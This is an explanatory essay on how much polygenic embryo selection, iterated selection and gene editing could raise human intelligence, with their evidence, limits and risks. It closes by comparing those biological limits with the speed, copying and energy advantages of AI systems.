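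The score worked less well for people without European ancestry, because nearly all the people whose data was used to build it were European and the markers in a score are less reliable in other populations. The score was 89 percent as strong in Hispanic children as in white American children, 66 percent as strong in African Americans and 59 percent as strong in East Asians, though the last figure is based on only 136 children. If the same loss applies between siblings, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would fall from 7.3 points to 4.8 for African American couples and 4.3 for East Asian couples.

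The gain may also be smaller for wealthier families, who are the likeliest to pay for IVF and screening. Gusev cites studies in which genetic differences accounted for less of the variation in schooling and test scores among better-off people. But Herasight's team found, in about 5,000 children, no sign that parents' income or education changed the score's effect, so the question is unresolved.

### Does the score survive comparison between siblings?

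Other researchers found a much steeper loss within families. They tested how well a score built from a public study of intelligence predicted general intelligence (g) in British twins born between 1994 and 1996, whom they followed over time. Among unrelated people, the correlation rose from 0.20 in childhood to 0.30 in adulthood. Between fraternal twins, it rose only from 0.12 to 0.15. About half of the score's predictive power in adulthood therefore came from differences between families. For height, nearly all of the predictive power remained within families.

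It is not clear why the two teams disagree. Herasight left data on years of schooling out of its score because schooling strongly reflects family background, but the twin researchers also used a score based on intelligence for these tests. Differences between the people studied may explain the disagreement. UK Biobank's volunteers are better educated and healthier than average, so their families may differ less from one another, and family background would then contribute less to the score's predictions. When the twin researchers adjusted for family income, education and occupation, the share of the prediction that remained within families rose from 57 to 78 percent, averaged over all the cognitive and educational measures. The twin results are also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 0.08 on the adult figure.

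This disagreement matters more than the one over measurement error. Without the correction for that error, Herasight's Biobank figure gives a gain of 5.8 points from ten embryos instead of 7.3. If the company's score lost half its strength within families, as the twin researchers' score did, the gain would be about 4.3 points even with the correction.

The correction is reasonable, because random error in such a short test hides part of the score's effect. But it is accurate only if the test otherwise measures g, and the test may partly measure a narrower skill with words and numbers. Herasight's team addressed this by estimating g from several tests, and got a within-family correlation of about 0.44 in both samples. This makes it less likely that the correction introduced a large error.

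It also helps reconcile the company's result with Gusev's limit, which does not include such a correction. Before correction, Herasight's score accounts for about 13 percent of the variance (0.355²), just under Gusev's maximum of 14 percent. If the tests behind that maximum were as unreliable as Biobank's, correcting for that would raise the limit from 6 points to about 8. Still, it would be surprising for a score to be so close to its maximum already. Either Herasight's method is unusually good or the true maximum is higher than 14 percent.

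Gusev also describes a puzzling result from one analysis of UK Biobank. Variants that seemed to raise a person's own cognitive scores tended to go with lower scores in children whose parents carried them, with a correlation of −0.59 between the two effects. Gusev thinks some unknown bias is a more likely explanation than genes that help a child and then harm that child's children. Sibling comparisons largely avoid this problem in estimates of how much a couple would gain, but the result is a reason to doubt that anyone fully understands what the scores measure.

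### From the best embryo to a baby

The formula assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, but many embryos don't. Karavani and colleagues estimate that 35 percent of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60 percent when she is 40. Others don't survive freezing, fail to implant or miscarry. If the chosen embryo fails for any of these reasons, the couple has to use the one with the next-highest score.

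Suppose half of all embryos could become babies, whatever their score. Choosing from ten is then roughly like choosing from the five that would have survived, and the gain falls from 7.3 points to 5.3. With five embryos, the gain falls from 5.6 points to 3.1. At the twin study's correlation of 0.15, five embryos would add only about 1 point. Using the weaker scores of 2016 and data from two groups of IVF patients, Gwern modelled these losses and found average gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points.

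Older couples lose the most, because they start with fewer embryos and a larger share of them are abnormal. Someone could go through IVF several times to collect more embryos, but each round is expensive and uncomfortable and carries some risk. Making eggs from stem cells could remove the shortage, and would also let people repeat selection over several generations in the laboratory.

Parents may also care about other traits. If they give equal weight to several unrelated traits, Karavani and colleagues show that the gain in each one shrinks:

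gain per trait = gain from selecting on one trait ÷ √(number of traits)

Parents who selected for four traits at once would get half the gain in each, so a gain of 7.3 IQ points would become 3.7. They would lose less if the scores for those traits tended to rise together.

### How much one family could rely on

Couples who select an embryo are not guaranteed the average gain. Karavani and colleagues give an example in which average parents choose from ten embryos using a score that accounts for 15 percent of the variance in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, but 95 percent of such children would fall between 88 and 125, compared with 73 to 127 without selection. This comparison overstates how much selection narrows the range, because the narrower range also assumes that the score and the parents' IQs together capture all genetic influences on IQ. Even under that assumption, about one child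 in four would score below 100.

They also tested selection on real families, using height because they had no intelligence data. They took 28 families with 3 to 20 grown-up children and treated each set of siblings as if they had been embryos. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only 7 families, and in 5 families that child was shorter than the siblings' average. But across all the families, the top-scoring children were taller than their siblings' average by about as much as the theory predicted. The height score accounted for about 24 percent of the variance in height, so a less predictive score for intelligence would pick the most able child even less often.

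Gusev notes that a person's IQ score typically changes by 8 points when they retake the test a month later, which is more than embryo selection would add. So parents couldn't tell from one child's test whether selection had worked. The gain could still be real, because averaging over many children would cancel out testing errors but not a genetic advantage.

### No results from children yet

Nobody has published evidence that children chosen by a polygenic score are more intelligent. The first baby born after this kind of screening arrived in mid-2020, according to Gwern, so the oldest are about six. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the method experimental and says most of the data come from models rather than clinical results. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of breast cancer scores, says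 the effects on children's long-term health are unknown and that nobody has fully tested the scores on embryos.

Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told Michigan Public (2026) that current evidence does not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of the scores, especially for complicated traits such as IQ. Klugman also worries that parents could unknowingly choose an embryo prone to a serious disease. This could happen just as easily with an embryo chosen at random, so selection increases the risk only if the variants that raise the score also make the disease more likely. The evidence from siblings is enough to expect some gain in intelligence, but it comes from people who were not selected as embryos.

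A trial could settle how much choosing among embryos raises intelligence by randomly assigning couples to have their embryos ranked either by genetic score or in the usual way, by how healthy they look. It would need about 140 children in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5-point gain in IQ, and about 390 for a 3-point gain. The children would also have to grow up before the trial could measure the full effect, because the heritability of intelligence rises with age.

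## How far could repeated selection or gene editing go?

Choosing the best of ten embryos adds about 7 IQ points under favourable assumptions, and testing more embryos adds little more. Scientists could achieve larger gains by breeding from the chosen embryos in the laboratory and then selecting again, or by editing the DNA. In theory, either method could produce people more intelligent than anyone who has lived.

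### Several generations in the laboratory

In iterated embryo selection, nobody is born until the last round. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* quotes the procedure that Shulman and Bostrom described in 2014:

1. Read the DNA of a batch of embryos and pick those with the highest polygenic scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, in six months or less.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make another batch of embryos.
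4. Repeat until the genetic change is large enough, then implant an embryo.

Ten rounds of embryo selection would take about five years, compared with 270 years for ten ordinary generations. *Iterated embryo selection* credits the current form of the idea to Shulman in 2009, while Gwern traces it to a 1998 proposal by the geneticists Chris Haley and Peter Visscher.

Selecting repeatedly works better than selecting once from a larger batch, because each new batch varies around the average of its parents, which selection has already raised. With ten embryos per round, the average score would rise by about 1.1 SD each round, or about 11 SD over ten rounds. No single batch could match that, because an embryo that far above its siblings would never turn up by chance.

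Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add less than 65 IQ points, and ten rounds less than 130. They assumed a genetic score that captures far more of the genetic influence on intelligence than any existing one. Simple multiplication gives 37 points after five rounds and 73 after ten with the within-family correlation of 0.45 that Herasight reported, or 12 and 24 points with the 0.15 from the British twin study.

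The real gains would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the variation that the next one needs. The geneticist Alan Robertson worked out a rule in 1960 for how far ordinary breeding can go:

total gain < 2 × effective population size × gain in the first round

The effective population size measures how fast a breeding group loses variation, and a group with only a few closely related parents loses it quickly. If scientists started with one couple and crossed a brother with a sister in every round, the effective size would be about 2.6. With a first-round gain of 7.3 points, the total gain would stay below about 38 points, however many rounds they ran. Such close inbreeding would also give the child two copies of many harmful variants that do little damage as single copies.

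With an effective size of 50, Robertson's limit rises to 730 points. Gwern notes that breeding experiments typically reach a tenth to a third of this limit, but that reading genomes could prevent the loss of some useful variants. So a large gain needs many donors, and the child would have little DNA from any one of them. Gwern therefore expects such a programme to replace egg and sperm donation. If a woman used the enhanced sperm with her own egg, her child would get about half the gain.

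### Which steps already work?

Scientists can already take stem cells from an embryo and read its DNA, but they can't yet turn human stem cells into working eggs or sperm. They have done this in mice and produced fertile offspring. *Female Reproductive System Assembloids in Health and Disease*, a review from September 2026, reports that researchers have turned human stem cells into early forms of the cells that give rise to eggs. In some experiments, these cells went on to resemble eggs and form the egg's outer coat.

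The DNA must also carry the right chemical tags, which help control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry different patterns of tags, and an embryo needs both to develop normally. A cell can therefore have the right DNA and still be unable to become a healthy child. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for this research, argues in *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025) that getting the tags right is the main bottleneck, ahead of improving polygenic scores or making a cell with the desired genome. The September 2026 review also lists faulty tagging among the risks to future children.

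Another difficulty is that cells pick up mutations when grown for many rounds. Some of these mutations help cells survive in a dish but are also linked to cancer. Benson-Tilsen thinks sequencing each cell line's whole genome and discarding the damaged lines could probably solve this.

Livestock breeders may use iterated selection before it is used in humans. *Revolutionize livestock breeding in the future* (2018) describes a similar cycle for farm animals. *Recent advancements to increase success in assisted reproductive technologies in cattle* (2024) reports progress in making cattle stem cells, but the work it cites on turning stem cells into egg and sperm precursors was in mice. For humans, *Iterated embryo selection* reports a median forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that the first baby from a stem-cell egg or sperm would be born by 2033. That birth would show only that the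 conversion can work once, while iterated selection has to repeat it many times.

Another method would select whole chromosomes. Parents pass on a random mixture of each pair of chromosomes, so good and bad ones mostly cancel out. Gwern calculates that taking the better chromosome from every pair in both parents would add about 2.1 SD, or 32 IQ points, using a genetic score that captures a third of the variance in intelligence. Selecting the best of ten embryos with the same score would add only 9 points. Chromosome selection might also avoid much of the marking problem, but it would require moving intact human chromosomes into a cell, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

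### The coin model

Even if all these steps worked, selection could only combine variants that already exist. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, the physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) argues that there are easily enough of them. Treat each variant as a coin that lands on heads if a person has the favourable version. With *N* fair coins of equal value, the average number of heads is *N* ÷ 2 and the SD is √*N* ÷ 2. For 10,000 variants:

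average = 5,000 and SD = √10,000 ÷ 2 = 50

A person with the favourable version of all 10,000 variants would have 5,000 more favourable versions than average, which is 100 standard deviations. The chance of this happening naturally is one in 2^10,000, a number with more than 3,000 digits. For simplicity, this model counts each variant once, although people carry two copies.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

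| Assumption | Distance from average to maximum |
|---|---|
| 10,000 equal variants, both versions equally common | 100 SD |
| The same, but a few have large effects and most have small ones | 71 SD |
| 10,000 equal variants, unfavourable version in 10 percent of cases | 33 SD |
| 1,000 equal variants, both versions equally common | 32 SD |

Hsu needs only a much weaker result, that the maximum is far beyond the 6 SD at which he places von Neumann, and all four versions give that result. He concludes that some possible genomes would produce people as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person. Hsu's own evidence for 10,000 variants was poor because it came from a few thousand people and the random error was larger than the signal, but much larger studies have since produced similar numbers.

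If heritability is one half, one genetic SD of intelligence is worth 10.6 IQ points, so a gain of 100 SD would give an IQ of about 1,160, a level at which IQ has no meaning. The calculation also ignores how the brain would have to change to reach it. If the genetic correlation between intelligence and brain volume is also about 0.24, raising intelligence by 100 genetic SD would make the brain about 24 genetic SD larger. That increase of more than 2,000 cubic centimetres would bring the brain to roughly the size at which Hofman expects a primate brain's processing power to peak. The coin model counts unused variants but can't be used to predict at what point the brain would stop responding to them.

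### Maize that ran out of oil before it ran out of variants

A maize experiment in Illinois shows the difference between these two limits. In the 1890s, breeders began sowing seed from the plants with the most oil in one strain and the least in another. After more than 100 generations, according to the geneticist James Crow, whom Hsu quotes, the strains differed by about 32 times the original SD, and oil content was still rising in the high-oil strain. This was far outside the original range, even though the breeders started with a small number of plants.

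The oil content of the low-oil maize strain fell almost to zero, where it could fall no further. When the breeders reversed the direction of selection, oil content rose again, so plenty of useful genetic variation remained even though the trait had reached its limit. Intelligence has no such obvious endpoint, but it could also stop rising while thousands of unfavourable variants remained.

The breeders measured the oil in real kernels every generation, so they could see whether selection was working, and plants that failed to grow left no seed. A laboratory using iterated embryo selection on humans would have neither check. It would rely on a score calculated from people with ordinary genomes, and no one would learn whether the score still worked until an embryo from the final round had grown up.

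A score also loses power when nobody updates it, partly because each time chromosomes exchange pieces, a few of its markers become separated from the variants that matter. Gwern guesses that a score for intelligence would fall to about 10 percent of its power within five to ten rounds of selection. That decline seems too steep for markers close to the variants they track. A marker and a variant 250,000 DNA letters apart separate in roughly one generation in 400, so about 97 percent of such pairs would still be together after ten rounds. But the score would also weaken as the favourable versions it identifies became universal among the embryos, because those versions would no longer distinguish one embryo from another.

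### How many IQ points is a high score worth?

Benson-Tilsen converts selection on a score into IQ with a simple rule:

gain in IQ = SDs of selection × correlation between score and IQ × 15

Selection of 10 SD adds 60 points at the correlation of 0.4 that Benson-Tilsen uses, or 50 if the correlation is only one third. The variants that the score misses stay at their usual mixture, so an embryo with a score never seen before could still become a person within the known human range. Raising an average child to 7 SD above the mean in actual intelligence, a level so rare that probably nobody alive has reached it, would take 17.5 SD of selection at a correlation of 0.4.

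These figures assume that the score's correlation is causal and stays the same at extreme scores. Benson-Tilsen says the estimates should fall in proportion if less of the correlation is causal.

### The claim for 500 edits

Gene editing could give an embryo a chosen variant that it didn't inherit. A tool such as CRISPR finds a target stretch of DNA and cuts or alters it, and the cell's repair machinery completes the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos. But *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 essay by a co-founder of a gene-editing company, estimates that only about five edits are possible in the first day, before the embryo's cells divide, which is far too few to have much effect on intelligence.

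The essay proposes editing stem cells instead. A technician would make some edits, grow copies of the cells, read their DNA, discard those with mistakes and repeat. The finished cell would have to become an embryo, which raises the problem of chemical marking again. In 2023 Sergiy Velychko and colleagues reported a way to make stem cells that are better able to form a whole animal, but nobody has shown that an edited human stem cell can become a healthy child.

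*How to Make Superbabies* puts the gain from 500 edits at about 50 IQ points, compared with 12 from choosing the best of 500 embryos. The company's founders later raised the editing estimate to about 85. They lowered it to correct a mistake in a formula and to allow for variants that affect a child only through the parents. But after talking to an embryo-selection company, they assumed a more accurate score, which raised the estimate by more than the two corrections had lowered it.

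If 10,000 variants matter equally, their effects add, and heritability is one half, each favourable copy adds about 0.15 IQ points, so 500 of them would add 75. It is hard to know which 500 to change, and whether their effects would still add up if one person carried them all.

### Markers and exaggerated effects

Gene editing requires better knowledge of which genetic variants affect intelligence than embryo selection does. In a single round of selection, a marker is useful as long as the embryo inherits the causal variant along with it, but editing only the marker does nothing. Sasha Gusev stresses in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* that most of the associations genetic studies find are not causal.

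Jan Christian Refsgaard, who critiqued the essay in detail, suspected that more than half of the variants were only markers. If half of the 500 edits did nothing, a gain of 85 points would shrink to about 43. The founders' figure already includes part of this reduction, because they used a statistical method to estimate which variant in each region is the likely cause. They expected better data to improve the choice of edits.

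Refsgaard also thought that the estimated effects were too large. Every estimate contains some random error, and anyone who picks the largest ones tends to pick those that error has inflated. If true effects and errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, the usual correction is:

expected true effect = estimated effect × true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

If the two variances are equal, the true effects will be half the estimates on average. The founders' method corrected for this within each region of the genome. Refsgaard objected that it did not correct across more than 1,000 regions, so the effects of the regions with the largest estimates would still be overestimated. In the exchange that followed, he accepted that the method otherwise probably followed good practice. His main objection was to using it so far outside the data.

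### When effects stop adding up

About 95 percent of people have IQs between 70 and 130. A model can be accurate in that range and badly wrong at 185, where the founders' revised estimate would put a child who would otherwise have had an IQ of 100. Testing the model on the general population would hardly reveal the error, because so few people have IQs near 185.

A reader's comment on *How to Make Superbabies* raises the possibility that genetic variants adjust some property of the brain that has a best value, such as how easily neurons fire. If so, a few edits would move the property towards that value, but hundreds could push it too far.

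Suppose that ability falls with the square of the distance from the best value, and that the average person is 5 SD below it. Raising the property by *k* SD then gives a gain proportional to:

*k* − *k*² ÷ 10

A rise of 1 SD gives a gain of 0.9, close to the 1 that an additive model predicts. A rise of 5 SD gives the largest possible gain, 2.5, which is half of what the additive model predicts. A rise of 10 SD gives no gain at all. Among ordinary people, however, the curvature would account for only about 2 percent of the genetic variance in ability. The effects of variants could therefore seem almost perfectly additive in every existing study even if the peak were only a few SD away.

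Hsu gives another reason why additivity in ordinary people is weak evidence. If the unfavourable version of a variant has a frequency of 10 percent, only 1 percent of people have two copies. Even large unusual effects of having two copies, or of combining several rare variants, then contribute little to the differences between people. This matters less when the aim is to remove rare harmful variants, because the favourable version is then the common one. In this example, 81 percent of people already have two copies of it. Any two such common versions have occurred together in most people, so they are unlikely to interact badly. The danger is greater when the favourable versions are rare.

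Editing adds a risk that selection mostly avoids. Selection passes on long stretches of DNA that have already worked in living people, while changing a single letter by editing can create a combination with nearby letters that has never existed before. Benson-Tilsen notes that the nearby letters may have evolved to work with the original one, although such cases could be uncommon.

In reply to Refsgaard, the founders pointed to the former basketball player Shawn Bradley, who is 7 feet 6 inches tall and has none of the usual disorders that cause extreme height. Different calculations put his height between 7 and 8.6 SD above average. Gwern describes a study that calculated Bradley's genetic score for height from 2,900 variants, which together explain 21 to 24 percent of the variance in height. If the variants' effects simply add up, someone that tall should score about 3.3 to 4 SD above average,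 and Bradley scored 4.2. This suggests that the effects on height do add up, but the evidence comes from one man, and many small genetic changes may raise height more easily than intelligence.

Gwern considers additivity a reasonable assumption up to 5 or 10 SD, but calls anything beyond about 5 SD unknown territory. Trusting the arithmetic even up to 5 SD seems optimistic, because the only direct evidence on intelligence comes from people within the existing range, and Bradley's case concerns a different trait.

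### Chickens that can hardly walk

Chickens bred for meat show that successful selection can cause problems. *How to Make Superbabies* reports that they are about 40 SD heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly because breeders combined existing variants. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks the 1957 strain weighed about 0.9 kg and the 2005 strain about 4.2 kg.

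The birds' legs and hearts have not kept up. In a 2008 study of 51,000 British meat chickens around 40 days old, Toby Knowles and colleagues found that more than a quarter walked poorly and about 3 percent could hardly walk at all. Breeders tolerated this because they sell the birds at a few weeks of age. Parents would give health far more weight, as the essay argues, but they could only select against harms that somebody had already measured. A problem that appears at age 50, or only in people with extreme scores, would not be in the data.

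Genetic correlations measured in living people give a rough idea of the side effects on known conditions. Raising the genetic part of intelligence by 5 standard deviations, or about 53 IQ points, using a typical sample of variants would increase autism from 2 percent of people to about 12 percent and reduce schizophrenia from 1 percent to less than 0.1 percent. The brain would be about 8 percent larger, which is well within the present range and would cause little extra difficulty at birth.

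Selecting on several traits at once could prevent much of the rise in autism, but intelligence would increase less. Gwern suggests selecting for health at the same time, and either forbidding a change of more than 5 SD in any trait or counting each further step against an embryo. *How to Make Superbabies* advises that the first edited children should stay close to the range of existing people. Immune genes need particular care because some variants that cause disease today protected people from past plagues and might protect them from future ones.

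### Checking the result

If a child reached an IQ of 185, existing tests could not confirm it. The founders accepted in their reply to Refsgaard that tests could probably be validated only up to between 150 and 170. Above that, researchers would have to judge people by their achievements, which also depend on education, interests and luck.

Gwern proposes moving only a few SD at a time and studying the resulting people before going further. Researchers could then measure the new variants' effects, look for unexpected illnesses and correct the score, much as maize breeders did every year. But people take about 20 years to grow up, so three such steps would take about 60 years, even if the laboratory work for each took only a few months.

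## How do the limits on enhanced humans compare with those on machines?

Enhanced people would still take about 20 years to grow up and think with ordinary neurons. Neither restriction applies to computers. Nick Bostrom listed the advantages of computers over brains in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts reprints the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The table combines Bostrom's figures with some for present hardware.

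| Property | Human brain | What enhancement might change | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | up to about 200 pulses a second | little | about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | at most 120 metres a second | little | up to 300 million metres a second |
| Size | 1.35 litres | perhaps a third larger | a warehouse or more |
| Power | about 20 watts | rises with brain size | 700 watts for one chip, many megawatts for a data centre |
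| Working memory | about four chunks | unknown | hundreds of thousands of words of text |
| Copying | genes only | nothing | the whole system, in minutes |
| Testing a new design | about 20 years | nothing | hours to months |

### Speed and size

A processor switches about ten million times as fast as a neuron. Bostrom points out that a brain can't fit much more than a hundred sequential steps into anything it does in under a second. It compensates by doing many things in parallel, which works well for recognising a face but badly for a long calculation in which each step depends on the last. Enhancement could do little about this speed limit, because neurons that fire much faster run short of energy and fill up with sodium.

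But a machine with fast switches doesn't necessarily think ten million times as fast. An AI model stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, which play roughly the part of synapses, and a chip has to fetch them from memory before it can use them. Suppose a model had 10¹⁴ weights, about as many as the brain has synapses, and each took up one byte. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would need 1,250 of them. Each chip can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so reading all its weights once takes:

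80 ÷ 3,350 ≈ 0.024 seconds

The model could therefore use all its weights only about 40 times a second, which is no faster than an active neuron fires. The same chips could work on many problems at once, since each reading of the weights can be used for all of them. Many models are faster because they are smaller or use only some of their weights for each word. Bostrom imagines a mind 10,000 times as fast as ours, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. This is physically possible, but it would require a much smaller model or hardware that moves data much faster than an H100.

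Faster signals also allow a larger machine. Bostrom calculates how big a system can be if a signal must be able to reach any other part and return within 10 milliseconds. At 120 metres a second, a signal travels 60 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds available each way, which limits a brain to a sphere of about 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom's limit for an electronic system is 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet.

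The figure for brains is too high, because only the fastest axons carry signals at 120 metres a second. Signals between the hemispheres typically travel at 6 metres a second and cover 3 centimetres in that time, so our brains already fail Bostrom's test, and larger brains would fail it by more.

### Memory, copying and redesign

People can hold about four chunks of information in mind at once, while current AI models can take in hundreds of thousands of words. Bostrom warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's memory chips, and the comparison with AI models calls for the same caution because a model may overlook a detail in a long text. But designers can add memory to a machine, while nobody knows how to increase the number of chunks a person can hold.

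Bostrom also cites an estimate that an adult retains about a billion bits of information, or 0.125 gigabytes, which is less than a cheap phone holds. The brain's synapses could in principle hold several hundred thousand times as much, so lack of space is probably not why people forget.

Machines' greatest advantage may be that their skills can be copied. Korteling and colleagues note that a human skill stays in the brain that learned it, whereas an AI system's skill can be transferred directly to every similar system. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can send in 80 seconds. A clone of von Neumann would be born with none of his knowledge and would probably grow up less able than he was, since the identical twins of top scorers tend to score lower than they do.

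Copies of a program could also pool what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies updating one another every hour, and expects copies that share a goal to avoid many of the disputes that slow human organisations. But they would also share faults, so a thousand copies might all miss the same mistake.

Machines are also easier to redesign. A developer can change part of a model, test it and undo the change if it fails. The developer may not know in advance which changes will help, just as a geneticist doesn't know which of thousands of variants to edit. But a failed experiment on a model wastes some computing time, while a failed edit to an embryo affects a person for life and may not show for decades. Bostrom adds that people find seeing easy and geometry hard because the brain has specialised machinery for vision. Developers could give a machine equally specialised machinery for programming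 or engineering.

### How much computation does a brain do?

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts about how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain. One method counts the signals that arrive at synapses:

operations per second = synapses × pulses per synapse per second × operations per pulse

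The human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 pulse a second. If imitating the effect of a pulse takes 1 to 100 operations, imitating the brain would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith finds this range plausible and thinks 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough.

Another method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ operations a second to match the brain at under 10 percent.

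The computer scientist Tim Dettmers thinks that even 10²¹ is an underestimate and that such a machine is out of reach this century. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, a reply to Dettmers, treats the amount of computation that brain-like methods need as an open question.

When Carlsmith wrote, a $10,000 chip performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ at the low precision that AI models use, and Nvidia's later B200 performs about twice as many. So one H100 reaches Carlsmith's central estimate, a hundred reach the top of the plausible range, and a million reach Dettmers's figure. Carlsmith cautions that a computer also needs enough memory and the right software. Memory looks like a harder requirement than speed, since one H100 could do the arithmetic but storing a weight for every synapse would take 1,250.

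Enhancing the brain would hardly change these estimates. A brain a third larger would need roughly a third more computation, which is small compared with the estimates' 10,000-fold range. If better wiring made a person more intelligent without adding synapses, the estimates might not change at all.

### Is the brain close to the limit of energy efficiency?

Korteling and colleagues describe brains as millions of times more energy-efficient than computers, but Carlsmith's estimates suggest a much smaller gap. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, it does about 35 times as many operations per joule as an H100 chip running at 700 watts. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain would be 3,500 times as efficient as the chip, while at the bottom the chip would be about three times as efficient as the brain.

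*Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) argues against comparing power alone and instead considers the energy used per token, which is a word or part of a word. A typist who writes two words a second with a 20-watt brain uses 10 joules per word. A 700-watt chip uses less energy per word if it produces more than 70 words a second in total, which is feasible when it runs a medium-sized model for many users at once. This comparison doesn't account for the quality of the words or everything else the typist's brain is doing.

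Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computing hardware, argues that the brain is already near the practical limit. Landauer's minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts per bit, but Cannell thinks a useful device has to use far more. He estimates that a synapse, which works with signals of varying strength, needs about 6,000 electronvolts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules, to multiply two of them with 8-bit precision. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that takes about 1 watt. He estimates that sending signals through the brain's wiring needs up to another watt. The brain's 20 watts would then be only about ten times Cannell's practical minimum.

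The main objection is that these energy requirements come from a particular way of building computers. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* calculates that digitally multiplying two 8-bit numbers need not take more than 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell replied that his claim covers only conventional computers, which lose the energy in each bit as heat when they erase it, and that nobody knows whether computers that recover this energy will ever be practical.

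A prize contest on the question produced a more concrete counterexample. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces one winner's calculation for 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable. The cable loses 0.906 watts while carrying up to 160 billion bits a second, so the loss for each bit over each millimetre is:

0.906 ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ × 100,000) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

The cable's figure is well under a hundredth of the minimum of about 10⁻¹⁴ that Cannell had given for wires. This shows that Cannell's minimum isn't a law of physics, but not that chips could be equally efficient, because such a cable is far too thick to go inside one. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical".

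Even if Cannell is right about the kinds of chip that engineers can build soon, efficiency wouldn't limit how intelligent a machine could be, because a machine can use more power. If it needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain for the same work, it would use 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in most rich countries. No enhanced person could run a brain on 20 kilowatts, because the blood couldn't supply the fuel or carry away the heat.

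### Learning from little

The brain's clearest remaining advantage is in learning. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. A brain running at 20 watts for 30 years uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours. Training a model on 10,000 H100s for 100 days would use about 17 million kilowatt-hours, or 3,200 times as much. But a company has to train the model only once. If its copies did the work of more than 3,200 people, the training would have used less energy per worker than a human brain does in 30 years.

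People also need far fewer examples than machines to learn, as the Stanford neuroscientist Surya Ganguli said in a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Surya Ganguli* (2026). Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day encounters about 220 million by the age of 20. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, 50,000 times as many. This comparison slightly overstates the human advantage, because a child also learns from seeing and touching things and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. A trained model can also learn some new tasks from a handful of examples, as Korteling and colleagues note of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

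Learning from few examples matters most where examples are scarce or expensive, as in a new field of science. A machine can make up for slow learning with more practice where a computer can generate problems and check the answers, as in much of mathematics.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now solve problems that the best human specialists had failed to solve for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis, which most specialists believed, was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true together. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the refutation, and other researchers posted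 simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that one of its models had found the central method with no human input.

In October OpenAI published a method for multiplying two large grids of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, in a number of steps that grows as *n*^2.25. Outside researchers have since re-proved that result. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no faster method exists, which Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Decades of human work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

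These results come from fields where a computer can check a proof line by line, so they are weaker evidence about work in which nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. But they are at least as impressive as what most people hope an enhanced mathematician might do, and unenhanced people built the machines that produced them.

### Twenty years or a few months

A child conceived now would turn 21 in 2048 and could begin research around then. That child could benefit only from today's embryo selection, which adds a few IQ points, because the methods that might add 50 or more don't yet work in humans. In 2014 Bostrom allowed five to ten years to improve genetic prediction, ten for people to adopt the method, and 20 to 25 for the children to grow up. Those 35 to 45 years put any large effect on society at around 2050 or later.

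AI companies replace their leading models within months. At one new model every six months, developers would release more than 40 before the child turned 21, and each could build on what they had learned from the one before. A treatment that worked on adults would avoid the wait, but it would have to improve a brain that has already formed, and no known treatment raises adults' general intelligence (g) by much.

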